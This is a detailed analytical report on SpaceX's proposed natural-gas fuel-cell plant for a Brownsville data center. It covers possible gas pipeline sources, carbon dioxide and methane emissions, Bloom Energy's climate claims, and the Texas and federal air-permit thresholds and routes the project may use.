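### Pipelines near the port

As far as public reporting shows, SpaceX has not announced where the data center's gas would come from. Two large pipeline projects pass close enough to be possible sources. Both are projects of Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, according to Rainforest Action Network's *El Valle del Río Grande* (2024), a campaign briefing for investors.

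The existing Valley Crossing Pipeline runs 160 miles from Agua Dulce, a major Texas gas hub, to the Port of Brownsville, and connects offshore with a line to Mexico. Enbridge agreed to expand it for Texas LNG and to build a 10-mile branch to Texas LNG's terminal. SpaceX would need an expansion of about the same size, or capacity that another customer gave up.

Enbridge's second project, the Rio Bravo Pipeline, would supply Rio Grande LNG, a much larger terminal. According to Deceleration, the pipeline is under construction and the terminal's first production unit is unfinished. The Sierra Club, which opposes the project, says one of the pipeline's compressor stations would be near the port on Highway 48. The highway runs along the north side of the ship channel and SpaceX's tract is to the south, so a branch to the data center would probably have to cross under the channel. The Sierra Club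 also points out that, according to the pipeline's project description, growing regional demand is expected to lead to extra pipe and compression.

Texas has plenty of gas and is adding pipelines quickly. EIA's *Most planned natural gas pipeline capacity additions in 2026 and 2027* (2026) lists 29.7 billion cubic feet a day of planned new capacity starting in the state, more than 40 times what the fuel cells would need. The harder problem for SpaceX is securing firm pipeline capacity on the last stretch to Brownsville by the time the fuel cells arrive. A plant without a grid connection would also stop if that supply failed, and gas is hard to store in the quantities it would need.

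### SpaceX's own pipeline and gas leases

SpaceX is building its own gas business, mainly to fuel its largest rocket, Starship, which burns methane. Reuters' *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets* (2026) describes an eight-mile pipeline that would end at Starbase. According to Pipeline Technology Journal's *SpaceX to Build 8-Mile Gas Pipeline to Ramp Up Starship Launches*, a SpaceX affiliate told the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates pipelines in the state, that it expected to have the line in service by late January 2027.

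Starpipe probably wouldn't supply the data center. It would start at the Port of Brownsville, on 83 acres that SpaceX was negotiating to lease, and run eight miles east to the launch site. The data center tract is about 13 miles west of the launch pad, so the pipeline probably starts a few miles east of the tract and leads away from it. The pipe is also only 16 inches wide, and a line of that size and length would carry roughly 200 to 400 million cubic feet a day, depending on the pressure.

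That is still far more than the rockets need now. Each Starship launch uses about 630,000 gallons of liquid methane, equal to roughly 52 million cubic feet of gas. The 25 launches a year that federal regulators allow would use 1.3 billion cubic feet, which the fuel cells would consume in less than two days. Even a thousand launches a year would need about a fifth as much gas as the data center. Starpipe's spare capacity may be meant for future launches or for other equipment at Starbase. Oil and Gas Watch's *SpaceX gets into gas pipeline business to fuel rockets*, published the day before SpaceX applied for the fuel cells, describes the line as serving launches.

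Stan Lindsey, an oil and gas consultant in Texas, suggested in the full Reuters story carried by BIC Magazine that Starpipe could draw gas from the Valley Crossing expansion, which would pass near Starpipe's starting point. A separate branch to the data center could use the same source, though this is an inference from the map.

SpaceX may eventually produce some gas itself. It has signed more than 100 oil and gas leases with Texas landowners since 2023, according to land records that Reuters reviewed. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in June 2026 that the company was looking into drilling. Fortune (2026) later found that SpaceX was recruiting a gas trader, to be based at Starbase or Cape Canaveral. The trader could help buy gas for the data center, but SpaceX advertised the job months before the fuel-cell application and also needs gas for its rockets.

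SpaceX's own wells are a much less likely source of gas for the fuel cells. Assuming each well produced 5 million cubic feet a day, SpaceX would need about 140 and would have to keep drilling as their output fell. Saleem's *As SpaceX Gears up To Build Natural Gas-Related Infrastructure* describes a far smaller earlier plan, with at least five wells and a 250-megawatt power plant near the launch site, and puts the nearest productive gas field at least 70 miles away. Leases and drilling plans may save SpaceX money later, but a data center due in the next year or two will almost certainly need gas from other producers' wells.

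### Carbon dioxide

Bloom Energy's data sheet lists 679 to 833 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. These rates match the heat rates multiplied by about 117 pounds per million Btu, the standard emission factor for natural gas. Bloom described a similar method in a 2019 securities filing, calculating carbon dioxide from the volume of gas its units use. Almost all the carbon in the gas has to leave as carbon dioxide, so this estimate is much more reliable than the one for carbon monoxide.

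Running at full output for a year, the plant would emit 12.8 to 15.7 million tons of carbon dioxide based on Bloom's range, or 15.4 million at the lifetime average efficiency. At 80 percent load and the same average efficiency, it would emit 12.3 million. The next table compares the fuel cells with other ways of making the same 37.67 million megawatt-hours from gas. The turbine and engine rates come from *On-Site Power Using Solid Oxide Fuel Cells*, a set of slides by Panati, a Bloom vice president. The combined-cycle rate assumes a new, efficient plant with a heat rate of 6,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

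| Equipment | Pounds of CO₂ per MWh | Million tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells, new | 679 | 12.8 |
| Combined-cycle plant, new and efficient | about 750 | 14.1 |
| Fuel cells, lifetime average | about 817 | 15.4 |
| Fuel cells, worn | 833 | 15.7 |
| Reciprocating engines | about 990 | 18.7 |
| Simple-cycle turbines | about 1,135 | 21.4 |

Over their lifetime, the fuel cells would emit about 28 percent less carbon dioxide than simple-cycle turbines, which don't use their exhaust heat, and about 9 percent more than a new combined-cycle plant running at peak efficiency. The 9 percent gap could close, because combined-cycle plants lose efficiency below full load and a data center's own plant needs spare capacity. It could also widen if the fuel cells lose efficiency faster than Bloom expects. The median California project in Patel's data fell to the bottom of Bloom's efficiency range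 in its fifth year.

Bloom's slides leave combined-cycle plants out of the comparison. They also list the 54 percent lifetime efficiency alongside emissions of only about 340 kilograms (750 pounds) of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A fuel cell would have to be about 59 percent efficient to emit that little, based on Bloom's data sheet.

The emissions estimate for SpaceX's plant can also be checked against permits for other data center plants. Oil and Gas Watch (2026) lists annual greenhouse gas limits of more than 17.5 million tons for a 4.5-gigawatt plant in Pennsylvania and up to 33 million tons for GW Ranch. These limits equal 3.9 and 4.3 million tons per gigawatt, compared with about 3.6 million for SpaceX's fuel cells. SpaceX's plant would be somewhat cleaner by this measure, but it would still be one of the largest sources of carbon dioxide in Texas.

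Emissions estimates depend heavily on how many hours a plant is assumed to run. SpaceX projected that the 250-megawatt plant it once planned near the launch site would emit 9,858 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, while a critic cited by Saleem calculated more than a million. SpaceX's figure would fit a plant that ran about 1 percent of the time, but a plant that powers AI training would run nearly all the time.

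### Methane leaks

Some of the methane in natural gas escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines before it reaches a customer. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down within decades, so its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide depends on the period used. A ton of methane counts as about 30 tons of carbon dioxide over a century and more than 80 over 20 years. Bloom Energy (2018) used an older value of 25.

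If 1 percent of the plant's gas leaked before reaching it, the methane leaked each year would cause as much warming as about 1.5 million tons of carbon dioxide, measured over a century, or 4 million tons, measured over 20 years. Estimates of U.S. gas leakage mostly fall between 1 and 3 percent, and some surveys of the Permian Basin in West Texas have found higher rates. At 3 percent, the leaked methane would cause nearly as much warming over 20 years as the plant's carbon dioxide.

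Leakage doesn't change the ranking of the equipment, because each gas plant's share of the leakage rises with the amount of gas it uses. However, Bloom's data sheet gives no rate for methane that passes through the fuel cells unused. SpaceX's application lists 188 tons of VOCs, but that total normally excludes methane.

### Bloom's climate claims

Bloom's profile in an Oak Ridge National Laboratory catalog says its technology has "a low CO2 footprint", and its data sheet claims far lower carbon emissions than "legacy technologies". These claims depend on what the fuel cells replace. In its 2019 filing, Bloom compared its units with the grid power plants they would displace, some of which burned coal. The Brownsville plant would mainly serve new demand, so most of its carbon dioxide would add to existing emissions.

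Bloom Energy (2025) also advertises a "net" rate of 461 to 615 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for units whose waste heat runs a cooling system. These units emit as much carbon dioxide as they would without the cooling system, but Bloom subtracts the emissions it says the cooling saves. The saving could be real at a data center, which needs cooling all year. The published accounts of SpaceX's application don't mention such a system.

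Bloom's fuel cells can use hydrogen or biogas, but SpaceX applied to run them on natural gas. Running 4.3 gigawatts on hydrogen would take about 2 million metric tons a year, about a fifth of current US production, most of which is made from natural gas. Making that much hydrogen from water would use about 12 gigawatts of electricity. Biogas is even scarcer, and Bloom estimated in 2018 that all the feasible biogas in California could supply 1.26 gigawatts.

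Carbon capture is a more serious possibility. The ceramic layer keeps most of the air's nitrogen away from the fuel, so the exhaust from the fuel side is about 62 percent carbon dioxide, according to Panati, compared with 4 percent for a gas turbine. Separating it should therefore take less energy. Panati puts the cost below $50 per metric ton, or about $700 million a year for SpaceX's plant, and says capture would add 20 to 30 percent to the space needed. Those are a seller's figures, and SpaceX would also need pipes to collect gas from thousands of units and somewhere to store it. Until a permit or contract includes that equipment, it is sensible to assume that all the carbon dioxide will go into the air.

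### Why 15 million tons does not trigger federal review

The Clean Air Act requires Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) review for new plants that could emit 250 tons a year of an air pollutant, or 100 tons for certain kinds of plant. SpaceX's fuel cells would emit 250 tons of carbon dioxide in about nine minutes. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that greenhouse gas emissions alone can't make a plant subject to this review.

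The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun counting greenhouse gases in 2011, after it set limits on them for cars. At the statutory thresholds, PSD applications would have risen from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, by the agency's estimate, and would have covered many ordinary buildings, so the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 75,000 or 100,000 tons. The Court held that the agency could not change thresholds that Congress had written into the law, and that Congress had never meant the program to reach so far.

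Under the Court's ruling, regulators may require the "best available control technology" for a plant's greenhouse gases only if the plant already needs PSD review because of another pollutant. The EPA has applied this to plants that emit more than 75,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, and SpaceX's would emit about 200 times that. But the fuel cells' carbon monoxide emissions would be 5 tons below the 250-ton threshold for PSD review, so their carbon dioxide would not be reviewed either.

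It is less clear how much that review would now require. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards based on it, and opponents sued. The repeal dealt directly with vehicles, but those standards also first brought greenhouse gases into PSD permits. The repeal's effect on power plants is legally unsettled. Separate federal carbon limits for new gas plants, which the EPA has also moved to repeal, apply to combustion turbines, so they wouldn't cover fuel cells anyway.

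Even under the older approach, regulators rarely required carbon capture. They usually asked for efficient equipment and set a limit on emissions per megawatt-hour. Such a limit could force SpaceX to replace worn cells earlier, which would reduce the plant's gas use and carbon dioxide emissions.

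## Which air permit Texas requires

SpaceX needs a state air permit before it installs the fuel cells, and Texas has four kinds. If the plant emits less than 250 tons a year of each pollutant, SpaceX can probably use a standard permit, which TCEQ can grant within weeks and without notifying the neighbors. If it emits 250 tons or more of any one pollutant, the plant would need PSD review, the federal process that requires public notice, air-quality modeling and the best available pollution controls.

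### The four routes

In *The Great Power Secession*, Hester (2026), who teaches environmental law at the University of Houston, describes Texas air permits as a series of tiers that favor speed. The table starts with the lowest tier, and its times are approximate.

| Route | Who qualifies | What the applicant must show | Public notice and hearing | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Small, common equipment | The equipment fits an existing rule | Usually neither | Days to weeks |
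| Standard permit | Equipment of a type TCEQ has already reviewed, at a site below the major-source thresholds | The equipment meets conditions written in advance | Neither, for generating units | Weeks |
| Case-by-case state permit | Other sites below the thresholds | This particular plant uses the best available controls and won't harm health | Notice, comments and possibly a hearing | Several months to a year |
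| PSD review | Major sources where the air meets national standards | Federal best available controls, plus modeling of the effects on air quality | Notice, comments and possibly a hearing | Six months to more than a year |

Permits by rule suit equipment such as emergency generators. An old *Fact Sheet* on Texas permitting lists a carbon monoxide limit of 250 tons a year for these permits, and the fuel cells would narrowly stay within it. But the limit for VOCs is 25 tons a year, and SpaceX expects to emit 188.

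TCEQ first issued a standard permit for electric generating units in 2001. The current version, the *Amended Air Quality Standard Permit for Electric Generating Units* (2007), covers engines, turbines and fuel cells. An owner registers, pays a fee and waits for written approval from TCEQ's executive director. SpaceX paid $900 to register its 35 turbines, according to The 956 Report. The public could comment on the permit's conditions in 2006, before TCEQ adopted them. It gets no notice of individual registrations and can't demand a hearing on them.

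For a case-by-case permit, TCEQ studies the particular plant and the applicant must publish notices. Anyone may comment. An "affected person", usually a close neighbor, may also request a contested case hearing, which resembles a trial before an administrative judge. The Texas Legislature has made these hearings harder for opponents to win. Since 2015, TCEQ's draft permit has counted as initial proof that the application meets the law, so opponents must produce evidence against it. A hearing also can last no more than 180 days.

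PSD review uses the same Texas hearing process but adds federal requirements. The applicant must model whether the plant would cause violations of national air standards and study its effects on visibility, soils and vegetation.

### Which route SpaceX is probably using

The plant's VOC emissions are too high for a permit by rule, and the totals SpaceX reported are just below the thresholds for PSD review. The plant therefore needs either a standard permit or a case-by-case state permit.

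The standard permit is more likely than a case-by-case permit. It covers fuel cells by name, and SpaceX used it for the turbines on the same tract two months earlier. SpaceX also has little reason to choose the slower case-by-case permit, since it has kept every pollutant below 250 tons. However, Walton and other reporters describe the filing only as an application for an air permit, which could mean either. The application form would show which permit SpaceX requested, because Texas uses Form PI-1S for standard permits and Form PI-1 for case-by-case permits.

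TCEQ approved the turbines 69 days after SpaceX registered them. The governor's pause on data center permits was in effect for part of that time. TCEQ resumed issuing them on 16 November, the day it approved the turbines, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026). At the same pace, TCEQ would approve the fuel cells around 21 January 2027.

Anyone who obtains SpaceX's standard permit file should be able to check its emission calculations, including whether the carbon monoxide total counts start-ups. Under a policy in TCEQ's *Announcements for New Source Review* (2026), the agency may reject registrations filed since 1 September that lack emission calculations, a project description or the manufacturer's data sheets.

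The fuel cells would easily meet the standard permit's only emission limits, which are for NOx. For units of their size, the limit is 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour in the eastern part of the state and 3.11 in the west. The boundary follows two interstate highways that end well north of Brownsville, so it isn't obvious which limit applies there, but Bloom's rate of 0.003 is only about 2% of the stricter one.

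The permit sets no limit on carbon monoxide. It requires the manufacturer or owner to certify each unit's NOx rate and to renew that certification at least every three years. The owner can renew it by following a manufacturer-approved maintenance schedule, without testing the exhaust. SpaceX could therefore comply with these conditions without measuring carbon monoxide, the only pollutant close to the federal threshold.

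The project is also unusually large for a standard permit. When TCEQ judged in 2007 that the permit protected public health, it drew on modeling of power plants between 50 and 2,000 megawatts. SpaceX's plant would be more than twice as large as the largest of these, though it would emit far less NOx than a 2,000-megawatt plant running at the permit's limit. The agency also wrote that it did not intend the permit for every configuration, and that unusual projects could seek a case-by-case review. TCEQ could therefore reasonably ask SpaceX to seek one.

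A newer alternative, TCEQ's *Air Quality Standard Permit for Natural Gas Electric Generating Units* (2025), can't apply because it covers only engines, allows no more than six at a site, and limits each to 400 hours of operation a year.

### The 250-ton and 100-ton thresholds

The lower PSD threshold, 100 tons, applies to 28 listed categories of plant. Regulators count each pollutant separately under either threshold, so they don't add SpaceX's three reported totals together and treat the plant as a 490-ton major source.

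One of the 100-ton categories is fossil-fuel steam electric plants that use more than 250 million Btu of fuel an hour. SpaceX's fuel cells would use about 30 billion Btu an hour, or 120 times as much, but they produce electricity without steam turbines, so the 250-ton threshold applies. The 100-ton threshold generally applies to combined-cycle gas plants because they have steam turbines.

The fuel cells don't seem to fit another listed category, such as "fuel conversion plants", though an opponent might argue that they do because they turn methane into hydrogen. That category is meant for sites like coal gasifiers, which make fuel for use elsewhere, while a fuel cell consumes its hydrogen within moments. If the argument succeeded, the threshold would be 100 tons, and either carbon monoxide or VOCs would make SpaceX's plant a major source. No plausible refinement of Bloom's emission rates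 would change that.

The New Mexico Environment Department seems to have read the thresholds the same way as SpaceX. It drafted an ordinary construction permit for Yucca's fuel cells, even though they could emit more than 100 tons of carbon monoxide and more than 100 tons of VOCs.

The same draft classifies Yucca's plant as a major source under Title V of the Clean Air Act, so the plant needs a federal operating permit. The Title V threshold is 100 tons for any kind of plant, so SpaceX will need this permit too. According to TCEQ, an operating permit collects the air rules that apply to a site but doesn't authorize construction. Federal rules give a new plant up to a year to apply after it becomes subject to the program, unless the state sets an earlier date. The public can then comment and petition the EPA to object, but SpaceX could already be running the fuel cells by then.

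Hazardous air pollutants have separate thresholds of 10 tons for any one substance and 25 tons for all combined. Scaling up Yucca's listed emissions gives about 2 tons of methanol and a third of a ton of benzene for SpaceX's plant. These thresholds are a greater concern for turbines and engines, which produce formaldehyde.

### Whether Cameron County's air meets national standards

PSD review applies where the air meets national standards. Elsewhere, the process is stricter, and a new major source must offset its pollution with cuts from other sources. The thresholds are often lower too, such as 100 tons for NOx in the San Antonio area.

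Cameron County has long been classified as meeting the standards for ozone and the other main pollutants. TCEQ approved the turbine registration, in which SpaceX's consultants used a 250-ton threshold for NOx, consistent with that classification.

Fine particulates are the least certain case. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and monitors in the Rio Grande Valley have recorded averages close to the new limit. The agency has since asked a court to strike it down. If the limit survived and the EPA found the county above it, new plants would face a 100-ton threshold for fine particulates and the gases that form them. SpaceX's fuel cells could then count as a major source, since Yucca's test rate implies about 115 tons of particulates a year from a plant of that size.

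### What staying below 250 tons avoids

Five more tons of carbon monoxide would make the plant major for that pollutant. Once a plant is major for one pollutant, PSD review also covers every other regulated pollutant it would emit in a "significant" amount, and the thresholds for significance are much lower than 250 tons.

| Pollutant | Expected from the fuel cells, tons a year | "Significant" amount, tons a year |
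|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 245 | 100 |
| VOCs | 188 | 40 |
| NOx | 57 | 40 |
| Fine particulates, at Yucca's test rate | about 115 | 10 |
| Greenhouse gases | about 15 million | 75,000 |

SpaceX would have to justify its controls for each of these pollutants. Under the usual federal method, the applicant lists every available control and rules out those that won't work. It must then adopt the most effective one left, unless it can show that the cost or side effects are unreasonable. Regulators might well accept the fuel cells themselves as the best control for NOx. For carbon monoxide, they would probably ask SpaceX to estimate the cost of exhaust catalysts.

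The modeling could be more useful to neighbors than the emission controls. It would predict pollutant concentrations at the property line and in nearby communities, accounting for the effects of low stacks and closely packed units. A standard permit does not require this site-specific study.

Even if a plant emits less than 250 tons, Texas requires best available controls for a case-by-case state permit, and TCEQ can ask for modeling. SpaceX would avoid both almost entirely only if its total emissions were below 250 tons and it used a standard permit.

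### When a limit on emissions counts

A company may lawfully accept a limit on its operations to stay below an emissions threshold. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source. They start with the plant's "potential to emit", which assumes that every unit runs at full capacity all year, and subtract only the emissions that an enforceable limit prevents.

SpaceX relies on such a limit for its turbines. If the 35 temporary turbines ran all year at the standard permit's limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 458 tons of NOx. SpaceX's registration caps them at 248.86 tons, about 54 percent of that, and TCEQ kept the cap when it approved the turbines, according to 凤凰网科技. The turbines must therefore run cleaner than the permit requires or run for fewer hours.

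An annual cap alone isn't enough. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific*, a federal court in Colorado ruled in 1987 that limits on a plant's hours or production reduce its potential to emit, but a general limit on its emissions doesn't. Regulators can check hours and fuel during the year. They usually want a rolling total that is updated monthly and includes start-ups and shutdowns, with enough monitoring to prove it. Hester adds that the EPA-approved version of Texas's rules counts only limits that the federal government can enforce.

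The Environmental Integrity Project and the Sierra Club used this reasoning in an April 2025 letter to the EPA and TCEQ. They argued that TCEQ had given standard permits to gas plants that were major sources, because the registrations capped annual emissions just below 250 tons but lacked rolling totals, limits on operating hours and adequate monitoring. The letter concerned plants that would supply the grid, but Hester thinks the argument "maps directly" onto data center plants. If a court agreed, the owners of those plants would have built without a required federal permit and could face lawsuits from private citizens.

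The fuel cells' 245 tons already assume full output for every hour of the year, so SpaceX doesn't need a limit on hours. The total depends instead on Bloom's emission rate. Under Texas rules, the maximum emission rates that an applicant states in a registration are binding, which would let TCEQ enforce them. But a rate is hard to enforce without measurements, and the standard permit requires certification only for NOx. If TCEQ grants a standard permit without adding carbon monoxide tests, opponents could adapt the letter's argument to the fuel cells.

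### How Texas has used its minor permits

A July 2026 Floodlight investigation, *This permit, common for dry cleaners*, found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. The permits covered more than 2,100 backup diesel generators and allowed nearly 2,500 tons of NOx emissions a year. More than half of the data centers estimated their emissions just below a level that would have required public input and a closer review. A Vantage data center near San Antonio, for example, received a permit for 99.8 tons where the threshold was 100.

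These estimates show that developers design their projects around the thresholds, which is legal, but not that the developers got the numbers wrong. Backup generators run for only a few hours in most years, so they usually emit far less than their permits allow.

A better comparison for SpaceX is OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene. Its developer, Crusoe, used minor permits for ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators, which together may emit more than 1,000 tons of air pollutants and 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The following year Crusoe applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that the whole project belonged in one permit. His argument also applies to SpaceX's tract. Crusoe said the first ten turbines would serve only as backup, though their permit allows continuous use.

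Texas can also permit gas plants quickly. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* reports that Misae Gas Power applied on 23 December 2025 to install 206 gas generators totaling 519 megawatts at a data center outside San Antonio. TCEQ approved them 22 days later. That timing fits a standard permit better than PSD review, which includes a public comment period of at least 30 days, so Hester is probably wrong to cite the case as an example of fast PSD review.

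The Environmental Integrity Project expects only about two dozen of the roughly 130 gas plants proposed in Texas to use a standard permit, which is quicker to get.

### GW Ranch and Project Matador

The two largest gas projects that TCEQ has permitted for data centers were far too big for minor permits. GW Ranch, the 7.65-gigawatt complex in Pecos County, is allowed to emit more than 12,000 tons of regulated air pollutants a year, or about 1,570 tons per gigawatt. SpaceX's fuel cells would emit about 114 tons per gigawatt, counting only the three reported pollutants. The lists of pollutants differ, but the gap is so large that a more careful comparison would still show one.

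Fermi America, co-founded by former energy secretary Rick Perry, plans a data center complex called Project Matador near Amarillo. In August 2025 it applied for 6 gigawatts of gas power. TCEQ approved the project on 25 February 2026, according to *Texas approves data center behemoth’s massive gas power play* (Plautz, 2026), which lists 93 turbines and more than 5 gigawatts. Hester lists 90 turbines. A month after the approval, Fermi asked for another 5 gigawatts.

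TCEQ's *Executive Director's Response to Public Comment* lists permit numbers for Matador's state permit, PSD permit and greenhouse gas PSD permit. Texas recently put Matador, which could release up to 24 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, through the greenhouse gas review that SpaceX would avoid.

Matador's review took about six months. If the review of SpaceX's fuel cells took as long, SpaceX would get the permit about four months later than it would at the turbines' pace. That delay matters to a company in a hurry, but PSD review in Texas doesn't hold up a project for years unless there is a hearing or a lawsuit.

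TCEQ's commissioners denied ranchers and the Sierra Club a hearing on Matador, although the agency's own Office of Public Interest Counsel recommended one. They also denied a hearing to neighbors of the 1.2-gigawatt Sandow Lakes plant, in a decision that opponents said took 45 seconds. The right to request a hearing in Texas is therefore weaker than it sounds. PSD review still produces a public draft permit, a modeling study and written answers to comments, all of which opponents can use in court.

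### The arguments for speed and for scrutiny

TCEQ told Floodlight that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including the rules on public participation. Its best argument for standard permits, made in the 2007 document, is that the NOx limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour matches the best available controls for large gas-fired plants. If the prewritten limit is already that strict, reviewing each plant separately would mostly repeat the same work. TCEQ also wanted the permit to encourage clean ways of generating electricity, and fuel cells are a good example. Crusoe points to local benefits, including new fire trucks and larger schools in Abilene.

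Critics say that residents learn of a project too late to influence it. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Floodlight that the public has no meaningful say once a developer has built the first part of a plant. She also doubts that TCEQ can enforce its permits, citing a backlog of more than 1,400 cases, of which the agency resolved 39 in a year. TCEQ replied that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that it took few enforcement actions because compliance was high.

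Another reason for scrutiny, according to Hester, is that the air permit is in practice the main state approval for a private power plant off the grid. Texas has no siting board for power plants and no state law requiring environmental reviews, and TCEQ has no authority over noise. Without notice of the permit, neighbors lose their main chance to raise any objection with the state.

For the fuel cells, TCEQ's argument is convincing on NOx but weak on carbon monoxide, which the standard permit does not limit. A case-by-case review focused on carbon monoxide, particulates and stack height would address most of the reasonable concerns about air pollution. A 30-day comment period would take less than half as long as the turbines' registration did.

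### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 the EPA proposed letting states decide how much public notice minor permits require. *Proposed rule could limit Texans’ voice on pollution permits* (Martinez, 2026) reports that environmental groups fear Texas would use this freedom to cut back public comments and protests. The EPA says the change would speed up permits without weakening emission standards. TCEQ would have to change its own rules first, so the proposal is unlikely to affect an application from November 2026. It also would not affect a standard permit for generating units, which is already issued without individual notice.

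*Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EPA also moved in July to remove data center power plants from the Acid Rain Program. That program covers units that burn fossil fuels, so the change could help the site's turbines but would do little for fuel cells.

A third change concerns what a company may build before it has a permit. Federal rules have long barred companies from starting permanent work on a major source without one, and the EPA often took that work to include foundations and pipes. In September 2025 the agency told an Arizona regulator that a company still waiting for its permit could put up parts of a building that emit nothing, and said it would revise the national rule. This would matter to SpaceX mainly if the fuel cells turned out to be a major source.

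For minor sources, the *Texas Administrative Code* (2022) requires a permit before "any actual work is begun on the facility", with an exception for some pending amendments to existing permits. In Texas air law, a "facility" is the individual piece of equipment that emits, not the whole site. SpaceX can therefore probably clear the land and build the data center while TCEQ considers the application. It can also order the fuel cells, but it can't start installing them until TCEQ approves the application.

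Waiting for a permit would therefore delay SpaceX less than the builder of a conventional power station. Bloom assembles its units in a factory, which means that much of the slow work on the site is on buildings that need no air permit. But once SpaceX has spent billions of dollars on a data center without a grid connection, TCEQ will find it harder to refuse a permit for the power supply.

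## Whether the fuel cells and the gas turbines count as one source

SpaceX's fuel cells and gas turbines would each stay just below 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. Together they would emit about 306 tons of NOx and well over 250 tons of carbon monoxide. Those totals would trigger PSD review only if TCEQ found that the two plants are both one source and one project. They are almost certainly one source. Whether they are one project depends on how SpaceX plans to connect, fuel and finance them, which it has said little about publicly.

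### The turbine registration

Trinity Consultants, an environmental consulting firm, registered the turbines for SpaceX on 8 September 2026. SpaceX plans to install 35 temporary turbines, then replace them with eight larger GE Vernova 7E turbines. The table uses the ratings that The 956 Report copied from the filing. Its last column shows each group's annual NOx emissions, assuming the group runs at full power all year and emits 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, the stricter of the standard permit's two limits.

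| Turbine | Number | Megawatts each | Megawatts in all | NOx at the limit, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 6 | 6 | 25.4 | 152.4 | 93.5 |
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 8 | 2 | 27.4 | 54.8 | 33.6 |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 9 | 27.1 | 243.9 | 149.6 |
| Solar SMT-130 | 18 | 16.48 | 296.6 | 181.9 |
| First phase | 35 | | 747.7 | 458.5 |
| GE Vernova 7E (second phase) | 8 | 88.56 | 708.5 | 434.4 |

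SpaceX would have to hold the turbines' NOx emissions to 0.076 pounds per megawatt-hour to run all 35 constantly within its first-phase cap of 248.86 tons a year. A diagram in the filing includes exhaust treatment, so the company may intend to do that.

SpaceX gave no dates for either phase, entering "TBD" for the start of construction and operation. It classified the site under industry code 7374, for computer processing and data preparation, but described its primary business as "Power Generation". The registration doesn't mention a data center. When The 956 Report published its article on 3 November, SpaceX had not said publicly what the turbines would power.

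Scott (2026) reports in *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* that TCEQ approved the turbines on 16 November, 24 days before the governor's pause on data center permits was due to end. The environmental group FracTracker Alliance obtained the permit through a public records request, so others should be able to get it too.

Reports disagree about how many permits SpaceX received that day. Scott counts eight approvals for generating plants, three of them for SpaceX. Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*, an Indian news report, describes three permits, each for a different developer. One is SpaceX's, one is for a plant for the CloudBurst data center near San Marcos, and one is for an Atlas Energy Solutions plant near Abilene. Jagran's version is more believable because it identifies the projects. But if SpaceX holds two more permits for the same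 tract, their emissions would also belong in the total.

SpaceX had started installing the temporary turbines before TCEQ approved them, according to Thomas's analysis of satellite images. Environmental groups complained to TCEQ about early construction on 13 November, the day SpaceX applied for the fuel cells. SpaceX replied that federal law lets such turbines run for up to a year without a permit, an argument it has also used in Mississippi.

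### Which eight turbines would stay

According to the registration, the temporary turbines run "pending installation of permanent units" and are removed as the eight new 7E turbines start up. Thomas describes the approved permit the same way. TechCrunch, as relayed by 凤凰网科技, instead reports that eight of the original 35 turbines would stay to power an AI data center with conventional chips, and that those eight alone would emit 244 tons of NOx a year.

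The turbines' ratings support the first version. The eight largest temporary turbines total only 217 megawatts. Running all year at the limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 133 tons of NOx, so emitting 244 tons would put them more than 80 percent over the limit. Eight 7E turbines could emit up to 434 tons within the same limit. Their rate would be 0.079 pounds per megawatt-hour if they emitted 244 tons, close to the rate implied by the first-phase cap.

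TechCrunch's figure therefore probably belongs to the second phase, and the reporter probably mistook the eight new turbines for eight of the old ones. This assumes that the stricter NOx limit applies at Brownsville. 凤凰网科技 also warns against subtracting 244 from 248 and concluding that the other 27 turbines would emit only four tons.

The discrepancy affects the legal argument. In the registration, permanent turbines replace the temporary ones, so the turbine project is complete without fuel cells. If SpaceX removed 27 turbines when the fuel cells arrived, the fuel cells would be replacing them, and the company would struggle to call the two projects independent.

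### Why the two plants are almost certainly one source

Federal and Texas rules treat equipment as one stationary source if the same person or company controls it, it belongs to the same industrial grouping, and it stands on contiguous or adjacent land. The EPA adopted these three conditions in 1980, after a federal appeals court held in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) that the agency could not combine equipment that people would not ordinarily think of as one plant.

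SpaceX applied for both the turbines and the fuel cells, which is strong evidence of common control. In a 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a business that processed its gas, the EPA defined control as the power to make decisions that affect compliance with air rules. The fuel cells might count as a separate source if another company owned and ran them, had that power over them, and sold SpaceX the electricity. SpaceX has announced no such arrangement, and using its own subsidiary would make no difference.

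The land condition is the easiest to meet, because both plants would stand on the same 444-acre (0.7-square-mile) tract. Most disputes about "adjacent" land involve much larger distances. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court considered gas wells scattered over about 43 square miles around a processing plant. The EPA had called the wells and the plant adjacent because they worked together, but the court held that the word refers to physical distance.

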